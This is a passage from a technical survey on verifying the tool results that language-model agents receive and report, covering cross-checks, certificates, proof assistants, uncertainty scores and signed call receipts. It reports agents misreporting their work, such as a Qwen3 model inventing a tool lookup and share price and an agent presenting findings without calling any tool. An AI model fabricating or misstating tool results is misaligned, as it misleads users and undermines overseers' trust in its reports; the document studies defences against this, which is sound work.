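| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

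Compare and Verify both lowered adoption with all three tools, whereas Kraishan's one-line instruction to check each result had no measurable effect. Yang and colleagues prefer Verify because it preserved accuracy. In search, though, nearly all of the accuracy lost under Compare came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. None of the other five models lost more than 0.7 points. Qwen also received the planted answer on far fewer questions under Compare, probably because it more often answered without searching. For the other models, Compare was about as safe in search as Verify.

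Compare relies on the model's own knowledge, so it helped most with facts that never change, cutting adoption from 72.6% to 60.0%. For fast-changing facts, adoption fell only from 80.3% to 76.0%.

The search test was unfair to Verify, because a different query usually led to the same false answer. On the ordinary web, a different query could lead to a correct page. Verify also takes effect only when the model notices a conflict, so it can't help with a false result that the model has no reason to doubt.

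In the code task, agents could get the correct answer from a different calculation, even though every output was wrong by the same factor. Suppose the agent needs the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05, and the software makes every number 25% too large. A program that prints the answer returns 8.81 every time. If the program instead prints the natural logarithms of 637.1 and 2.5, it returns 8.071 and 1.145. The error cancels when the agent itself divides the first by the second, which gives 7.05. Agents probably seldom did this, since Verify lowered adoption only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms, compared with a fall from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition, which models can easily do themselves.

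The Disclose instruction barely changed adoption, but adoption is a poor measure of its effect. An answer that gave the false value and clearly explained the conflict would still count as adoption, although the user would know to check.

### Requiring a different tool

A developer can build the second source into the system instead of relying on a prompt. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that look for faults in cloud computing systems. One agent decides what to verify, and another writes and runs the tool calls. The first agent can't reach a conclusion about a property until a set number of different tools have tested it. For example, the system might check whether a server is reachable by pinging it and also sending it a message.

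The table shows success rates when all tools worked and when one of them returned an empty result without an error.

| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool required | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools required | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

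Requiring two tools helped a lot, even when nothing was broken. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of that gain to dividing the work between two agents. But the version that required one tool divided the work the same way and did no better than the ordinary agent, so the second tool seems to matter more. When the system required three tools, it failed every task because it couldn't find three different ways to test the same property and kept trying until it ran out of steps.

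The extra tool didn't increase token use. With a broken tool, RIVA used at most 50,000 tokens on a task, compared with 90,000 for the ordinary agent, which often ran until it reached the step limit. However, an empty result is easier to notice than a plausible false one, and the broken tools hardly affected the ordinary agent's average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a second tool improves diagnosis than that it catches false values.

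### Asking the same tool a different question

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) provide the best evidence on separate checkers in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They studied databases that ignore part of a request and return a normal-looking answer. They sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 failed silently in at least one way. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of everything, up to 691 times too large.

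Their system, SilentGuard, catches such errors by asking the same database related questions. Suppose an agent asks how many samples are both human and frozen. The runtime also asks how many are human and not frozen, and how many are human. The first two counts should add up to the third:

N(human and frozen) + N(human and not frozen) = N(human)

If the true counts are 45, 75 and 120, the first two add up to the third. If the database ignores the condition about freezing, it returns 120 each time, and the counts no longer add up. This inconsistency shows that at least one count is wrong, even though all three come from the same database. Repeating the original question would only have produced another 120.

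Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on counting tasks in which the fault persisted. They compared SilentGuard with a second model, gpt-oss-120b, acting as a judge. They varied whether the judge saw the extra counts, and whether the runtime passed the judge's verdict to the agent as advice or blocked the results the judge flagged.

| Check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
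|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Every call repeated | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Judge without extra counts, advising | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| Judge without extra counts, blocking | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge with extra counts, advising | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge with extra counts, blocking | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Program compares counts and warns | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Program warns, and agent may say it can't tell | 18.2% | 83.5% |
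| SilentGuard (program compares counts and withholds) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A second model acting as a judge was almost useless without new evidence. With the evidence, it still made little difference as long as the agent could ignore it. The agents reported the suspect count anyway in 77.4% of the runs that the judge flagged. Letting the agents give no number helped on average, but the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count worked for all of them and for three frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs without a check and in none with SilentGuard.

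SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. With a fault present, it reported that it couldn't determine the count in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a wrong number would do harm, but not when a rough figure is enough.

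The system took 18.9 seconds per faulty run, compared with 47.2 seconds for the advising judge, but it used more tokens and sent extra queries to the database. Judges can cost far more in other settings. *Sherlock* (2025) found that checking a single output could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing it without a check, and cost up to 53.2 times as much. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that checking citations with language models costs about 100 times as much as with rule-based programs.

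Simple repetition can still help when a fault occurs only once. On ToolMaze tasks with such faults, sending every call twice gave a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also duplicated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so agents should repeat only calls that read data or that they can safely make twice.

### Checking the checker

A checker's output is itself a tool result. If an agent can't trust the original result without a check, it seems to need another check before it can trust the checker's output, and so on without end.

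This objection is decisive against a checker that knows no more than the agent. A judge without the extra counts could recognise a false count no better than the agent could, and a second such judge would have had the same problem. The objection also applies when the checker shares the original source of error, as when ToxicBench's agents checked one altered result against another.

An imperfect check can still be useful. The judge that saw the extra counts flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without one. Suppose a judge with these rates checks 1,000 tool results, of which 50 are false. It would flag about 41 of the false results and 132 of the correct ones. About nine of the remaining 827 would be false, so the error rate would fall from 5% to 1.1%. A second judge with the same rates and independent errors would lower it to about 0.2%, but one that missed the same errors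 as the first would add only false alarms. The developer can stop adding checks when the next one would cost more than the errors it prevents.

The regress can also end in a checker simpler than the thing it checks. SilentGuard's program only adds two numbers and compares the sum with a third, so a person can inspect it and see when it is valid. For instance, it assumes that every sample is recorded as frozen or not frozen, so missing entries would break the rule. Certificates take this approach further by having the tool supply whatever the simple program needs.

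Another way to stop the regress is to take the decision away from the agent. In *VReAct* (2026), the software that controls the agent enforces a judge's verdict, and the agent can't continue after a rejection. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) doesn't let any model award a pass by itself. Models may propose checks and review the evidence, but the system reports a check that fails or can't run as "not verified". Enforcement ensures that verdicts take effect, including wrong ones.

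Dip and colleagues' experiments show how a checker can approve wrong results. After they had finished designing SilentGuard, they wrote six new types of fault and ran 36 counting tasks with each. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts, all from faults that its check couldn't detect. With one of these faults, the database matched related words as well as the one requested, so its answers were wrong but still added up. They also tested a version that tried to repair suspect counts by calculating them another way. It returned 79 correct counts, compared with SilentGuard's 41, but also 102 wrong ones. In 49 cases, the repaired count was wrong but the system had marked it as verified.

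## Tools that return a proof or an error estimate

SilentGuard could catch a false count because checking that two numbers add up to a third doesn't require knowing what is in the database. Computer scientists were studying checks of this kind long before language models used tools. For some problems, a short program can confirm the answer of a long, unreliable program, especially if the long program also returns extra data to help with the check.

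### Checking a program one answer at a time

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) sets out a theory of checking a program while it is in use. Testing beforehand can't cover every input, and proving a large program correct is usually too hard, but a user who wants one answer only needs to know whether that answer is right.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. A checker receives an input and may run the untrusted program on that input and on others. It then outputs "correct" or "buggy", and for any whole number k that the user chooses:

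- If the program is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker outputs "buggy" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

With k = 20, the chance of a mistaken verdict is below one in a million in both cases. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, either verdict is acceptable.

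A checker could meet this definition by solving the problem with a correct program of its own, but then nobody would need the untrusted one. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time the checker spends on calls to the untrusted program.

Their own checker tests a calculation used in encryption, the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m. It relies on the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. For example, 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If a tool returns 4, the checker can pick another exponent at random, say 2, and ask the tool for the remainders of 3² and 3⁷, which are 2 and 3. The product 4 × 2 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 3, so at least one of the tool's answers is wrong.

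A faulty program that always returned 1 would pass this test, because 1 × 1 = 1. The checker therefore computes some simple cases itself, such as 3¹, and builds up from them to test whether the program is right for most exponents. Even with these extra steps, the number of multiplications the checker needs grows only with log log b, while the number needed by the fastest known way of computing the answer grows with log b. For an exponent with 2,000 binary digits, log b is about 2,000 and log log b is about 11.

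### Answers that come with a certificate

A tool can make checking easier by returning a certificate. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe programs that take an input x and return both an answer y and a certificate w. The checker receives all three and accepts only if w proves that y is the right answer for x. Blum and Kannan allowed checkers to be complicated and assumed that they were correct. McConnell and colleagues insist that the checker be simple and that it be easy for the user to see why the certificate proves the answer.

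Suppose a tool returns the factorization 8051 = 83 × 97. One multiplication is enough to check this, while finding the factors by trying each prime in turn would have taken 23 divisions. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical time. Checking takes less work because the tool has to search through many possibilities, while the checker looks only at the one the tool found.

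For other problems, the certificate is separate from the answer. If a tool reports that the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633 is 97, the checker can easily confirm that 97 divides both numbers, but there might be a larger divisor. The tool can rule this out by also returning the numbers −15 and 14, because

−15 × 8051 + 14 × 8633 = 97

Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must also divide the left side, and therefore 97, so it can't be larger than 97.

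A "no" can have a certificate too. For example, a user might ask a tool whether a group of people can be split into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they have quarrelled with. If so, the tool can return the teams, and if not, it can return a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The user needs to know why this ring rules out a split, but not why such a ring exists whenever a split is impossible.

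For yes-or-no questions, fast checking depends on the certificate. McConnell and colleagues point out that a fast checker for a bare "yes" or "no" would itself solve the problem, since one could run it on both answers and see which it accepted.

### Why developers adopted certificates

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote *Certifying Algorithms*, came to the idea after their software library, LEDA, gave a wrong answer without any warning. LEDA included a program that tested whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, along with such a drawing. They took some days to find the bug. They later changed the program so that it returns either a description of a drawing without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible.

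The checkers are much shorter than the programs they check. LEDA's program for this test has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. For pairing up as many points in a network as possible, the figures are 280 and 26.

Certificates can catch basic errors. When a user asked version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2. Substituting 2 into the first equation would have exposed the mistake.

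Producing a certificate, however, makes the LEDA drawing test between two and ten times slower. McConnell and colleagues knew of certifying programs for more than 100 problems, but also of some problems for which nobody had found a good certificate. They prove that any deterministic program can in principle return a certificate, but the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which the user usually lacks.

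### A random check of a matrix product

Some answers are quick to check even without a certificate. For example, multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) is slow, but Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast test of the result in 1977.

Take these two matrices, written row by row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The product of A and B is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a tool returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 in place of 50. To test C without computing the product itself, the checker picks a list x of random zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x.

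| Random x | A(Bx) | Cx | Error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Each x is equally likely, so one trial exposes the error half the time. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss it is 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. A correct product passes every trial.

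If C is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Changing the matching number in x from 0 to 1 changes the total for that entry's row, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose the error, whatever its size or position. With decimals, the checker has to allow for rounding, so it could miss an error of about that size.

For matrices with n rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications and one trial takes at most 3n². The test is more work than the multiplication when n is 2, but 20 trials take less than 1% of the work when n is 10,000. The checker must choose x after the tool has returned its answer, because a tool with access to x beforehand could return a wrong answer that passes. If x were (1, 0), for example, the test would miss any errors in the second column.

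### Proof assistants

Proof assistants extend certificates to almost any mathematical claim. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a user writes the claim in a formal language, a person or a program supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows fixed rules. The software that finds the proof can be as large and unreliable as a language model, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs.

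Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many cases. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small components, trained on three language models, that answer yes-or-no questions about chains of statements. The component learned the task in 23 training runs. The paper proves that all 23 of these components answer correctly at every size, as long as the statements don't form a loop and the question is about two different people. Lean has also checked the proof for nine of them.

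The same paper gives an example of an attempted proof exposing an error that random testing missed. One component that hadn't learned the task gave the right answer in all 3,000 random trials when it could run until its output settled. But the model reads the output before it settles, when the component is still wrong on chains of four or more statements, so the proof failed.

Proof assistants can also strengthen simpler checkers. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) do this in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* by formally verifying the checker. When the verified checker accepts an answer, the user has a formal proof that the answer is right, even if nobody could verify the program that produced it.

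### What the user still has to trust

With a proof, the user no longer has to trust the tool, only a few smaller things, including the kernel and the computer it runs on. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. But the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and a second kernel written by someone else can recheck the same proof, so the regress of checkers checking checkers can reasonably stop there. The user should also check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Lean lets an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add an unproved axiom, but it can list the axioms a proof depends on.

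The formal statement is a bigger risk for an agent, because the kernel doesn't check whether it matches what the user meant. Suppose a user wants a proof that a payment program never takes an account below zero. A model might define the balance as a natural number, which can't be negative. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, so the claim is true whatever the program does. The kernel would accept the proof, and the real account could still be overdrawn. A person has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

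Assumptions also limit what a correct statement covers. The proofs in *Attention at Absolute Zero* take each component's inputs as given, so how well the language model reads those inputs from text still has to be measured. Similarly, a tool can certify that a name is missing from an alphabetical list by returning the two neighbouring entries it would fall between, but if the list isn't in order, the name could be somewhere else in it.

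The checker also needs the original question. If an agent asks for the factors of 8053 and the tool returns 83 × 97 = 8051, the multiplication is correct, but 8051 is not the number the agent asked about. McConnell and colleagues therefore have the checker keep its own copy of the input, or prevent the program from altering the input.

Finally, the checker's verdict has to reach the agent intact. A tool's message that Lean accepted the proof is an ordinary tool result and could be false, so the runtime should run the checker itself. The SilentGuard experiments suggest that the runtime should also withhold an answer that fails, instead of only advising the agent.

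### Models trained to prove their answers

A language model can itself be the tool that returns a proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describe self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model gives an answer and then has to prove to a fixed program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The verifier may query the model before accepting or rejecting the proof. For instance, a model computing a greatest common divisor could supply the two multipliers from the earlier example.

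The first part of the method's guarantee, soundness, means that no model, however capable or deceptive, has more than a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Soundness comes from the verifier's design and doesn't depend on the model's training. The second part is how often the trained model gets the verifier to accept a right answer. Researchers have to measure this rate, which is an average over a particular set of questions.

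Suppose a model proves its answer to 90% of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1 in 1,000. Out of 10,000 questions, the verifier accepts 9,000 correct answers and, on average, at most one wrong one. If the questions become harder and the model can prove only 10% of its answers, the verifier accepts 1,000 correct answers and, on average, at most nine wrong ones. The model is much less useful, but fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. A model trained only for calibrated confidence has no such limit on its error rate when the questions change.

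The guarantee applies only to tasks for which someone can write a sound verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that this work relies on hand-designed verifiers, and instead studies trained ones. A trained verifier could cover tasks for which nobody knows how to write a verifier by hand, but its soundness would depend partly on how well its training worked.

### Results that have no certificate

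A certificate proves that an answer follows from data the checker already has, but many tools return new data. A bank can show that an opening balance and a list of payments add up to the closing balance, but not that the list is complete. A search tool could prove that a sentence appears in a news report without proving that the reported event happened. A weather service could not prove that its thermometer works by adding a signature, or anything else, to the temperature it returns.

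Statistical classifiers don't return a proof that their predictions are correct. A program that predicts from a blood test whether a patient has diabetes will sometimes be wrong even when it works as designed. But it can return a probability with each prediction, and the system can pass that probability on to the user.

### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

*Tools in the Loop* combines the tool's uncertainty with the language model's. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy assume that the tool call a affects the final answer y only through the result z. For a prompt x, the total uncertainty about the answer is then

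H(y | x) = H(y | z, x) + (H(z | a) − H(z | y, a)) + (H(a | x) − H(a | x, y))

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer after the model has read the result. One bracket is about the result and the other is about the choice of call. The term subtracted in each is the uncertainty that would remain if the answer were known. These subtracted terms are hard to estimate because they involve every call the model could have written.

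This problem doesn't arise when the answer depends heavily on the tool. For example, if the choice between two treatments depends on a patient's diagnosis, the diagnosis can be inferred from the answer, and H(z | y, a) is close to zero. The answer adds little information about the call beyond what the prompt already gives, so H(a | x) and H(a | x, y) roughly cancel. This leaves the short formula given earlier, H(y | z, x) + H(z | a).

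For example, a classifier that assigns probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% to three types of flower has an entropy of 0.57 bits. One that assigns a third to each type has 1.58 bits. If the language model gives the same answer every time it reads the result, its own term is zero, so these figures are the totals.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the formula on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built two sets of 150 questions, one from well-known data on iris flowers and one from well-known data on diabetes, and kept 120 questions from each for the test. The tool was a simulated classifier that picked a category at random on half the questions and gave a high probability to the right one on the other half. In a third test, the models used retrieved Wikipedia passages to answer 150 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, and the spread of the search scores served as the tool's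 uncertainty.

The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, as an average AUROC over the three models. Answers with the same meaning counted as one answer.

| Questions | Both terms added | Tool's term only | Model's term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.641 |
| Diabetes | 0.749 | 0.696 | 0.565 |
| BoolQ | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.578 |

Adding the two terms worked best on average, though most of the information came from the tool. The full formula did worse than the short one, averaging 0.706 for flowers and 0.654 for diabetes, probably because the researchers had only 30 examples to estimate the difficult terms from. The gain was smallest on BoolQ, where the models could answer some questions from memory and often had to reason about the passage.

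These scores are better than they look, because the tool picks one of three flowers at random on half of the questions. A third of those picks are right by luck, and the tool's entropy can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Even if the tool were always right on the other half and the model always followed it, the entropy's AUROC would be only 0.875.

The runtime calculates the score outside the conversation, so the model doesn't have to act on it. This helps because the models in the Seoul study made little use of reliability labels. But the runtime needs the model's token probabilities and several answers to each question (the researchers used ten). They also expect the short formula to become less accurate over several rounds of tool calls, as early errors accumulate.

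### When the tool's estimate is wrong

The simulated classifier reported low confidence when it was guessing. Real classifiers can be overconfident, especially about cases unlike their training data, and Lymperopoulos and Sarathy didn't test an overconfident one.

Even if a tool overstates its confidence, its own entropy ranks its results correctly as long as better results get higher confidence. The combined score may still rank them incorrectly. Suppose a tool that chooses between two categories is 70% likely to be right about one patient and 95% likely to be right about another. The model always gives the same answer for the first patient, but its answers for the second vary, which adds 0.5 bits to the second patient's combined score.

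| Patient | Total with accurate estimates | Total if the tool reports 90% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Second | 0.79 bits | 0.58 bits |

The first patient's result is actually more doubtful, but the exaggerated estimates make the second patient's look more doubtful, so a doctor with time to recheck only one result would choose the wrong one.

The formula also does not detect silent errors that persist. A database that returns the same false balance every time has an entropy of zero. If the model also repeats that balance every time, the total is zero bits, the lowest possible uncertainty, even though the answer is wrong.

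Adding a measured error rate for the whole tool wouldn't help the user find the wrong results, because it would raise every total by the same amount. The developer would have to measure the rate separately for different kinds of question.

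## Signed records of tool calls

A certificate can show that a tool's answer is right, but the user normally sees only the model's account of that answer. The model may miscount the results or describe a call it never made. In *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, for example, a model with no tools gave Apple's share price as $193.67 after reasoning that it had a tool to look up the price. A user can catch such errors by comparing the model's account with a log of the actual calls, and signed receipts make later changes to the log detectable.

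### How a receipt works

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system whose runtime writes a receipt for every tool call. The system uses two standard cryptographic methods, a hash function and a keyed signature. The hash function turns any data into a short string, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different string. The keyed signature combines the receipt with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid signature.

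Suppose a user asks for emails from Alice:

1. The model requests an email search. The runtime runs it and gets three emails.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the time, the number of results (3) and facts such as the sender's name. It signs the receipt and stores it.
3. The model receives the emails and the receipt's ID, but not the key.
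4. The model tells the user that there are five emails from Alice, and cites the ID.
5. The runtime looks up the receipt, compares 5 with 3 and flags the claim.

The model must also label each claim by its basis, such as direct tool output, inference or an outside source. For example, "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the runtime checks only that the emails behind it exist. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the labels. NabaOS treats a response without labels as having no evidence.

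The runtime writes, stores and checks the receipts itself, so an unsigned log that the model couldn't edit would also have caught the wrong count. A signature matters more when someone else could alter the log. But in Basu's format, the signature covers the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, not the count or the extracted facts. Someone could change the stored 3 to a 5 without invalidating the signature, although recounting the original emails would reveal the change.

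### Results on injected errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 had correct responses and 1,200 had an injected error, with 200 scenarios for each of six kinds of error.

| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a sender's name | 89.1% |
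| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| Invented web source | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. If 50 of every 1,000 responses contained such errors, it would catch about 44 of them and flag 38 correct responses.

The last row of the table depends on fetching the cited pages again, which takes 200 to 500 milliseconds. NabaOS also refetches pages for agents whose tool calls it doesn't control. The check can fail when a site blocks the request or has changed the page. It also can't show that the agent read the page, since the agent could have cited it from memory.

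The detection rates are probably too optimistic. Basu injected the errors in forms that match what the checker compares. A wrong count contradicts the count in the receipt, and an invented call has no receipt. Real misreports can be subtler, such as a misleading paraphrase with all the right numbers. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87.2%, and none of the six corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200.

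### What a receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that the holder of the key recorded a particular call and result, not that the result is true. A model that repeats a tool's silent error therefore passes the check, as Basu acknowledges. Responses that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the incorrect ones came from errors in the tool's output. If a tool were wrong 5% of the time, about 5% of the reports that repeated its results faithfully would be false.

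A receipt can count against a model that corrects its tool. In the Seoul study, the models that named Albert II instead of Laika as the first animal in orbit would have matched their receipts. A model that answered Laika would have had to contradict its receipt or present the answer as having no tool evidence.

NabaOS therefore uses ordinary software to check what the model reports about its tools. This is still useful because the software can catch a false report even when the model does not admit it. In the disaster-relief case from *AgentAbstain*, where the agent invented findings without calling any tool, the missing receipt would have been enough to expose the false report.

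### Moving the key out of the agent's software

A signature is only as trustworthy as the holder of its key. In NabaOS, the runtime holds the key, so a company that runs an agent for a customer could make the runtime sign a false record. Compromised software inside the runtime could do the same.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the key into a separate program between the agent and its tool servers. This program signs what passes through it and removes the key from the settings the servers can read. It also distinguishes calls that succeeded, calls that returned an error, calls the server rejected before running them, and calls during which the server crashed. The user has to trust this program, the software that launches it and the operating system. The agent must also have no other way to reach a tool, such as its own command line.

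A small classifier then looks for claims in the agent's reply that an action succeeded, and the software compares them with the receipts. This method was right on 93.2% of 250 test cases, but 100 of those came from conversations without tools, and the other 150 were example sentences and paraphrases. On 60 replies from agents that used real tool servers with planted faults, accuracy fell to 76.7%. The checker caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 replies that had none.

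The receipts did help. Without them, the classifier wrongly flagged 24 of those 34 replies and caught no more of the unsupported claims. Seven of the 13 false alarms that remained with receipts were honest reports of failure, such as "attempted X, but failed". Training a model on the checker's verdicts could therefore discourage the admissions that OpenAI's broken-tools training rewards.

Maxwell's software also merges near-identical web pages before it counts how many sources support a claim. In one test, it merged all 45 groups of copied articles, even after light editing. It merged only 40% when the copies differed in about 30% of their wording, and none when the copies were moderately restructured. Paraphrased copies of a false claim, like those in *EchoSpec*, could therefore still count as independent sources.

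### Records signed by the service

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that a receipt from the agent's own runtime does not protect against the company that controls the runtime. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the call signs the receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log that reveals any later change. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt without the service's key.

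This design could have exposed the alterations in the Seoul study, where the researchers changed the results after the tools produced them. If the search engine had signed its results, the altered text would not have matched the signed hash, but a receipt that the runtime signed after the alteration would still have been valid. Signatures would not help with the research databases that ignored part of a request, because the database itself produced the wrong count.

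A Sello receipt contains only hashes of the input and output. To discover that an agent reported five emails instead of three, the owner would have to get a copy of the output, check that it matches the hash, and count the emails. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and checking one takes about 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to the log.

The owner has to trust the service and the registry that links keys to services. A service that colludes with the company running the agent can sign a false record. The log can also leave out matching receipts, so a missing receipt doesn't prove that no call took place. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests that regulation or payment systems might change this.

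### Linking each claim to its evidence

A genuine citation and a genuine log can still be combined misleadingly, for example by attaching a citation from one run to a claim from another. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevent this by calculating one hash from the exact words of the claim, the passage it cites, the version of the document and the sequence of tool calls, so that if any of these changes, the hash no longer matches.

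The researchers' system, EC-Agent, detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When they moved claims between records, the combined record caught 99% of the changes, compared with only 18% for a citation plus a separate log. EC-Agent has no independent signer, so the user has to trust the software that runs the agent and records what it observes, because a record that was false from the start would still have consistent hashes. Someone able to rewrite the entire record could also recalculate the hashes, and only a copy kept elsewhere could reveal the change.

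Hu and colleagues check separately whether the cited passage supports the claim. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage, so it would accept "the drug was not effective" when the passage reads "the drug was effective". On 384 pairs of claims and passages, this rule accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims. Adding checks for conflicting numbers, names, dates and opposites reduced that to 7.3%.

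A valid record is little evidence that the answer is correct. In another of their tests, the agent had to answer each of 128 questions with the title of the first page it retrieved. Every record was valid, but only 7.8% of the answers matched the correct one.

### Proof that data came from a web server

Most web services don't sign their results, but it is possible to prove where data came from without their cooperation. Ordinary secure web connections use TLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic and lets the client confirm the server's identity. TLS alone doesn't let the client prove to others what the server sent, because the client and server share the keys that protect the data, and the client could use them to forge a transcript.

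Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, use TLSNotary to solve this. A third party, the notary, holds part of the information needed for the connection, so the client can't complete it alone. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript without seeing its content. The client can later reveal selected parts, such as a temperature, while hiding its password. The user has to trust that the notary and the server follow the protocol and keep their keys secret.

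The researchers measured the delay on calls to language models. They also tested an option with less overhead, a proxy inside a protected area of a processor. The proxy can read the traffic, and using it requires trusting the hardware.

| Model called | Direct | Hardware proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
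| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The delay grows because each request includes the whole conversation so far. A weather lookup would stay short, so its delay should stay closer to that of the first message. Routing services that build requests on an agent's behalf pose another problem. *TrustedARI* (2026) points out that existing notary systems may have to show the routing service the private content or prove the entire exchange with prohibitive overhead.

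The five designs differ in who signs the record and whom the user has to trust.

| Design | Who signs | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | The runtime | The runtime and whoever controls it |
| Epistemic Guard | A separate program | That program, the software that launches it and the operating system |
| Sello | The service | The service and the registry of keys |
| EC-Agent | Nobody | The software that runs the agent and records its actions |
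| TLSNotary | The notary | The notary and the web server |

### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output, without revealing private data such as a model's weights. The person checking the proof doesn't have to rerun the program. If a sub-agent's summary came with such a proof, the user could confirm that the promised model wrote it and that nobody changed it afterwards. But a model can run exactly as intended and still invent a fact, so the proof would not show that the summary is true.

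Basu rejects these proofs for interactive agents because they take minutes per query. That was a fair description of earlier systems such as zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The same paper proposes a method that commits to the run in 5.8 milliseconds and takes about 12 milliseconds to check. This method gives a weaker guarantee because it replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how neural networks behave.

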